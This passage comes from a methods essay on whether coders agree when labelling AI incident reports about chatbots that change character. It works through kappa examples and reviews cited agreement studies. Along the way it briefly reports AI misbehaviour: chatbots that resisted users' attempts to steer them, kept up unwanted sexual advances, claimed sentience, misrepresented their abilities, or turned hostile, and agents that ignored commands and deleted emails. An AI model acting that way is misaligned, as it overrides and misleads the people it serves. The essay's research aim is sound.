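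Finding someone to fill in the fields is harder. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors the editors had heard from submitted articles they came across. These contributors can't add what the articles omit. Companies could, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of new incidents had drawn a response since the database began tracking responses in 2023. The new legal duties to report serious incidents won't help outside coders much either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the European Union's rules nor California's require the reports to be made public.

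People also disagree about what a report is for. Sidhu and colleagues describe one view that it should contain enough information for a causal analysis, and another that it only needs to flag an incident for investigation. The three fields are small enough to include in either kind of report, but the information has to come from someone with access to the chat, usually the user. A reporter already interviewing the user could ask what they typed next.

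## Would two coders reach the same answer?

Nobody appears to have had two people independently code the same incident reports for the four markers, so their likely agreement has to be inferred from studies that used other categories. Most of those studies summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is easy to misread when a category is rare.

### What kappa measures

Two coders who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

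kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 when the coders agree exactly that often, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two coders read the same 200 incident reports and decide whether each describes a character failure. They disagree on 20 reports, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them.

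| Character failures are | Both yes | Both no | Only first yes | Only second yes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| rare | 5 | 175 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.28 |

When character failures are common, each coder says yes half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. When character failures are rare, each coder says yes to 15 of the 200 reports, or 7.5 percent. Chance agreement is then 0.075² + 0.925², or about 0.861, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.861) / 0.139, or about 0.28.

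The same 90 percent agreement produces very different scores, and the low one is a useful warning. In the rare case, at least one coder said yes to 25 reports, but both said yes to only 5 of them. Each coder's list of character failures would have 15 entries, and only 5 would appear on both lists. To get close to 0.80 with 15 yeses each, the coders could differ on only about six reports.

Kappa is lower when character failures are rare, even if the coders are just as accurate. Suppose each coder recognises 90 percent of real character failures and mislabels 5 percent of other reports as character failures, and their mistakes are independent. If half the reports describe character failures, kappa is about 0.72. If one in 20 does, kappa is about 0.41, because roughly half of the reports each coder labels as character failures are now mistakes. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between studies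 with different proportions of character failures.

Character failures are probably rare in the incident databases. In Li, Bickersteth and colleagues' study, the failure mode that best fits a hostile chatbot covered only about 7 percent of the generative AI incidents, and that mode also included many other kinds of behavior.

### Coders who worked from incident reports

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents, deciding separately whether each failure mode applied. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 for gradual drift in behaviour to 0.93 for an unclear agent role.

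The drift mode applied to 56 of the 695 incidents, so the 139 probably included about 11 cases of drift. If two coders both saw drift in 8 of the 139 and disagreed on 5 others, they would score 0.74. They would agree on 96 percent of the 139 incidents but disagree on 5 of the 13 that at least one of them called drift.

Two other modes are closer to the test of whether a stance survives an objection. "Insufficient control", with a kappa of 0.85, includes Roose's failed attempts to steer Bing's chatbot back to ordinary search. "Intervention or handoff failure", at 0.91, includes the companion chatbot Replika, which continued its sexual advances after users rejected them. In such cases the coder must decide whether the behaviour continued after the user tried to stop it. This part of the lasting-stance marker may therefore be easier to code than the figure for drift suggests. However, both modes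 also cover software agents that ignored commands, and a report that an agent kept deleting emails is easy to code.

Conditions in this study favoured agreement. The two coders had written the codebook with their colleagues and revised it over more than sixteen rounds. They repeatedly tested it on the same 200 incidents, some of which may have been among the 139. Outsiders with only the written definitions would probably agree less often.

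Wang and colleagues based each mode on observable evidence in the source reports, not on inferred intentions or mental states, and this practice should help outsiders too. Of the four markers, a new name fits this rule best. Coherent hostility fits it less well because a grievance is an attitude, and requiring coders to quote the grievance only partly solves the problem.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found lower agreement in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them before settling disputes. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By a common convention, only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, so they treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

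Their coders had to choose one primary failure mode per incident, while Wang and colleagues applied every mode that fitted. Two coders who see the same two problems in a report can easily disagree about which is primary. This is another reason to code the four markers separately and compute the label from them afterwards.

Jiao and colleagues found that coders agreed least at contested boundaries, such as the one between violating contextual norms and failing to comply with governance rules. A chatbot that turns on its user would most naturally count as violating contextual norms. They also used a yes-or-no flag for a plausible worst case when a report could not confirm that harm had fully occurred, and kappa for that flag was only 0.58. The "not determinable" value is meant to avoid a similar problem, which would arise if coders had to guess whether a hostile stance lasted.

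The weakest result comes from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which covers a project that uses language models to classify records from the AI Incident Database. In a pilot study, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises a near miss on an ordered scale less than a large disagreement.

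The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated ten types of harm per incident, but the legal figure is based on only ten. Severity is also a matter of degree, unlike whether a name appears in the text, and coders would face the same difficulty in judging how contemptuous a reply is.

Even a high kappa can be quite uncertain. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers labelled the causes of 156 production incidents, and a check on 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. For the reconstructed drift figures, with 8 agreed cases and 5 disputed ones, a standard approximation gives an interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

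### Coders who worked from conversations

The evidence is mixed on whether coders agree more when they have a transcript, even though a transcript contains much of what a news report leaves out.

For identity claims, the closest test with human coders is Moore, Anthis and colleagues' *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). They studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and wrote 28 codes for what the users and chatbots said. Seven of the researchers then checked 560 messages, with three of them judging each message after seeing the three before it for context. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.61 overall.

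Agreement varied widely between codes. It was 0.79 for a chatbot's claims to be sentient, 0.38 for misrepresenting its abilities, and −0.07 for dismissing counterevidence. With only 20 messages per code, any one of these figures could be far off, but the order makes sense. A claim to be sentient is usually explicit. To judge a claim about abilities, the coder has to know what the chatbot could really do. To tell whether a reply dismisses counterevidence, the coder has to compare it with something earlier. Identifying coherent hostility requires the same kind of comparison.

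The study also shows how the mix of cases affects kappa. For each code, a language model had flagged half of the sampled messages as matches, and the other half were random. Kappa among the human coders was 0.44 on the flagged messages and 0.56 on the random ones, but 0.61 on the two together. The coders and their rules were the same throughout, but combining likely yeses with easy noes made chance agreement less of a problem.

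Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures that ChatGPT users hadn't mentioned. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, annotated conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The researchers compared three ways of presenting the material on a sample of 10,000 conversations.

| What the two models read | Kappa for type of failure |
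|---|---|
| the full transcript | 0.52 |
| a short report of features already tagged in it | 0.81 |
| both | 0.68 |

The two annotator models agreed most when they read a feature report instead of the conversation. But that report combined tags from both annotators and a third model and showed where the three had agreed, so each annotator saw the other's opinions. Some of the agreement probably came from the report. A news report has a similar effect when it reduces a long conversation to a few quotations. Coders given transcripts might therefore agree less but answer more accurately.

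Potts and Sudhof's category "the drift" shows the effect of rarity in real data. It means that a conversation loses touch with the user's goal, which is different from persona drift. With the feature reports, the models agreed on 94 percent of conversations, but kappa was only 0.32. "The death spiral", in which the AI repeats itself despite the user's corrections, was also uncommon but had a kappa of 0.80. A rare category can evidently score well if its signs are distinctive enough.

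Some of the tagged features are relevant to persistence. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI and 0.32 for whether the user had changed the scope of the request. These figures suggest that coders will recognise objections more easily than changes of topic, though a change of scope isn't quite a change of topic. The sample provides little evidence about hostility itself, because it excluded conversations that WildChat had marked as adversarial or explicit.

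### Language models as coders

With thousands of incidents to code, researchers will probably give much of the work to language models, as Allmendinger and colleagues already have. MIT compared eight models' answers with those its two reviewers settled on after discussion. For severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with those answers at least as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other. For the legal risk level, four of the eight models had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the reviewers' answers less than would be expected by chance.

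MIT then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five classification schemes. But MIT had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so a fair test would need new incidents, which MIT plans to set aside.

Matching the human level is also limited evidence that the models code well, because the reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31. MIT also compared the models with the answer the reviewers settled on after discussion, but compared the reviewers with each other. Discussion tends to remove individual mistakes, so the models probably had an easier target.

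Over three runs on the same incident, Opus 4.6 repeated its answer 94 percent of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. If a model changes its answer, at least one of its answers is wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Moore and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash code all their messages, and its kappa against the human majority was 0.57. In the test sample, Gemini flagged 96 percent of the messages that the majority marked yes, but the majority rejected 39 percent of the messages it flagged. Among the randomly chosen messages, where real cases were rarer, the majority rejected 30 of the 49 that Gemini flagged.

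A model that flags too many messages could badly inflate a count of character failures, but it would be a good first filter. Moore and colleagues used one that way for their most sensitive codes. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing a user's violent thoughts, and kept 82.

### Can the CSET labels settle it?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has classified many of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and the database presents each annotator's labels as a separate set. Anyone could match the sets by incident number and compute kappa for each field.

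The result would be hard to interpret because colleagues reviewed the labels before publication. If they corrected some disagreements, the published labels would agree more closely than the annotators' original labels did.

None of the fields matches the four markers, either. The closest one records whether "detrimental content" was involved, which covers insults and threats along with deepfakes, scam emails and misinformation. Coders would answer yes for both Harrow and the single insult over the cover letter, so even perfect agreement on this field would not show that they could tell the two apart.

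A researcher could still use the labels to check whether two trained people find the same reports uninformative, since many fields allow "maybe" or "unclear". Coders of the four markers will often have to judge whether a report is informative enough.

### Expected agreement on each marker

The ranges in the next table are inferences from these studies, not measurements. They assume trained coders who work from news reports, answer yes or no only when the report gives enough information, and code about as many positive cases as negative ones. In an ordinary sample of incidents, with few positive cases, all four ranges would be lower.

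| Marker | Expected kappa | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New name | 0.8 to 0.9 | unclear agent role, 0.93 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Identity claim | 0.65 to 0.8 | claims to be sentient, 0.79 (Moore and colleagues) |
| Lasting stance | 0.5 to 0.7 | behavioural drift, 0.74 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Coherent hostility | 0.3 to 0.5 | severity of harm, 0.31 (MIT) |

Coders should nearly always agree that a report contains a new name. They will agree less often about where the name came from, which determines whether it counts. With Cursor's "Sam", one coder may infer that the company chose the name, while another may leave the question open.

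Identity claims are nearly as easy to spot, but the coder also has to judge whether the claim conflicts with the assigned character. Coders who hadn't studied the rule about credentials could disagree about a therapist chatbot that claims to have a licence.

The agreement figure for drift is probably too high to expect for lasting stance, since few coders will have been through sixteen rounds of revision. Some coders will also accept a reporter's word "repeatedly" as enough evidence, even though the proposed rule forbids it.

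Coders are likely to agree least on coherent hostility. They could quote the same lines to support opposite answers, as with Bing's two angry replies to Roose.

Transcripts should help most with lasting stance, because the coder can check what the chatbot said after an objection. They may help less with coherent hostility, because a longer text contains more remarks that a coder could connect into a grievance.

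Under persistence plus one, coders will probably agree on the final label about as often as they agree on lasting stance, because the label depends on lasting stance alone whenever one of the other markers is clearly present. Coders must also decide which markers to exclude because the user elicited them, and they are likely to disagree about how to distinguish a name the user supplied from a subject the user only invited.

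### How coders can agree and be wrong

Two coders can agree perfectly on a small set of well-described incidents. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 AI failures into six classes and gave 20 of them to an outside engineer, who saw only the class definitions and the incident descriptions. The engineer and Bajaj agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. With only 20 incidents, though, the true disagreement rate could still be about one in seven.

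Using an outside coder was a strength of the study. But a simple keyword program, using only titles and descriptions, also gave the same class as the author for 49 of the 50 incidents. Bajaj had developed the keywords on those same incidents, so the result doesn't show how well the program would do on others. It suggests that the descriptions contained strong cues to the intended class, which both coders could have followed.

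Two of the incidents, which involved invented legal advice or citations, could have been classified by either the model's error or its legal consequences. Both coders chose the consequences, but someone who wanted to know what to repair might have preferred to classify them by the error.

Headlines could also lead coders of character failures to agree on wrong answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 news reports call a chatbot "unhinged" or its "evil twin" in the headline, and two coders answer yes for exactly those 40. Their kappa is 1.00. But if the transcripts show a changed character in only 25 of those 40, and in 5 of the other 60, both coders are wrong about the same 20 reports.

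Shared prior knowledge can also make coders agree. Two people who remember the coverage of Bing may agree about its character without finding evidence in the report they are coding. Language models may well have learned from the same coverage, so agreement between two models isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

### A test of the four markers

A proper test would give two coders a news report of each case and two others the full transcript, so that no coder's memory of one version could affect their reading of the other. The coders should not have written the codebook, and they should not discuss the cases with each other. They could practise on Bing and Gemini, but the scored cases should be ones they haven't heard of.

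#### Enough positive cases

A random sample of incidents would waste most of the coders' time. In the earlier example, where each coder marked 15 of 200 reports yes, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.02 to 0.58 around the kappa of 0.28. With 100 yeses per coder and the same 20 disagreements, the interval narrows to 0.72 to 0.88.

A workable sample might contain 120 cases, chosen so that each marker is present in at least 40. A kappa of 0.70 would then have a confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.84. Because such a sample would contain a far higher proportion of character failures than a real database, the researchers should also publish how often coders agreed on yes and on no separately, so that others can estimate agreement where such failures are rare.

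#### Handling "not determinable"

Coders need the "not determinable" option, but it can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders both mark 80 of 100 reports "not determinable". Of the other 20, they both say yes to 6, both say no to 6, and disagree on 8, with each coder saying yes to 4 of those. Kappa is 0.76 over all three possible answers, but 0.20 on the 20 reports where they answered yes or no. The researchers should report both figures, along with the share of cases that each coder left undetermined.

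#### Where the cases could come from

Companies could supply complete conversations, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot analyse records that stay inside a company. Moore and colleagues instead obtained chat logs from users, recruiting some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The project removed identifying details from its members' logs. Some participants had already appeared in news stories, so at least a few cases exist as both news stories and chat logs.

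But those chatbots were mostly flattering or romantic, and the test needs hostile ones too. The researchers could create the missing cases by instructing a model to change character partway through some conversations and to produce a single insult in others. Journalists could then write a short article about each conversation. The researchers would know which conversations included an instructed change, and no coder could have read about them beforehand. These cases would show how reporting affects coding, but not how newsrooms choose what to report.

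#### Checking accuracy as well as agreement

A separate panel should read each full transcript and the chatbot's instructions, then agree on an answer for every marker. The researchers could then compare the coders' answers with the panel's as well as with each other's. They could also remove the headline from half of the news reports. If coders who see the headline agree more often with each other but no more often with the panel, the headline probably explains the extra agreement.

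If coders agree on lasting stance when they read transcripts but not when they read news reports, the definition is usable and the effort should go into better records. If they disagree whichever they read, the definition needs rewriting. Coders who read the news reports might also agree with each other but not with the panel. A study that reported only kappa would then make the coding look reliable when it was wrong.

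Coding 120 cases would take about 120 hours if two coders code each document, each spending ten minutes on a news report and twenty on a transcript. Obtaining the transcripts and convening the panel would probably take much longer.
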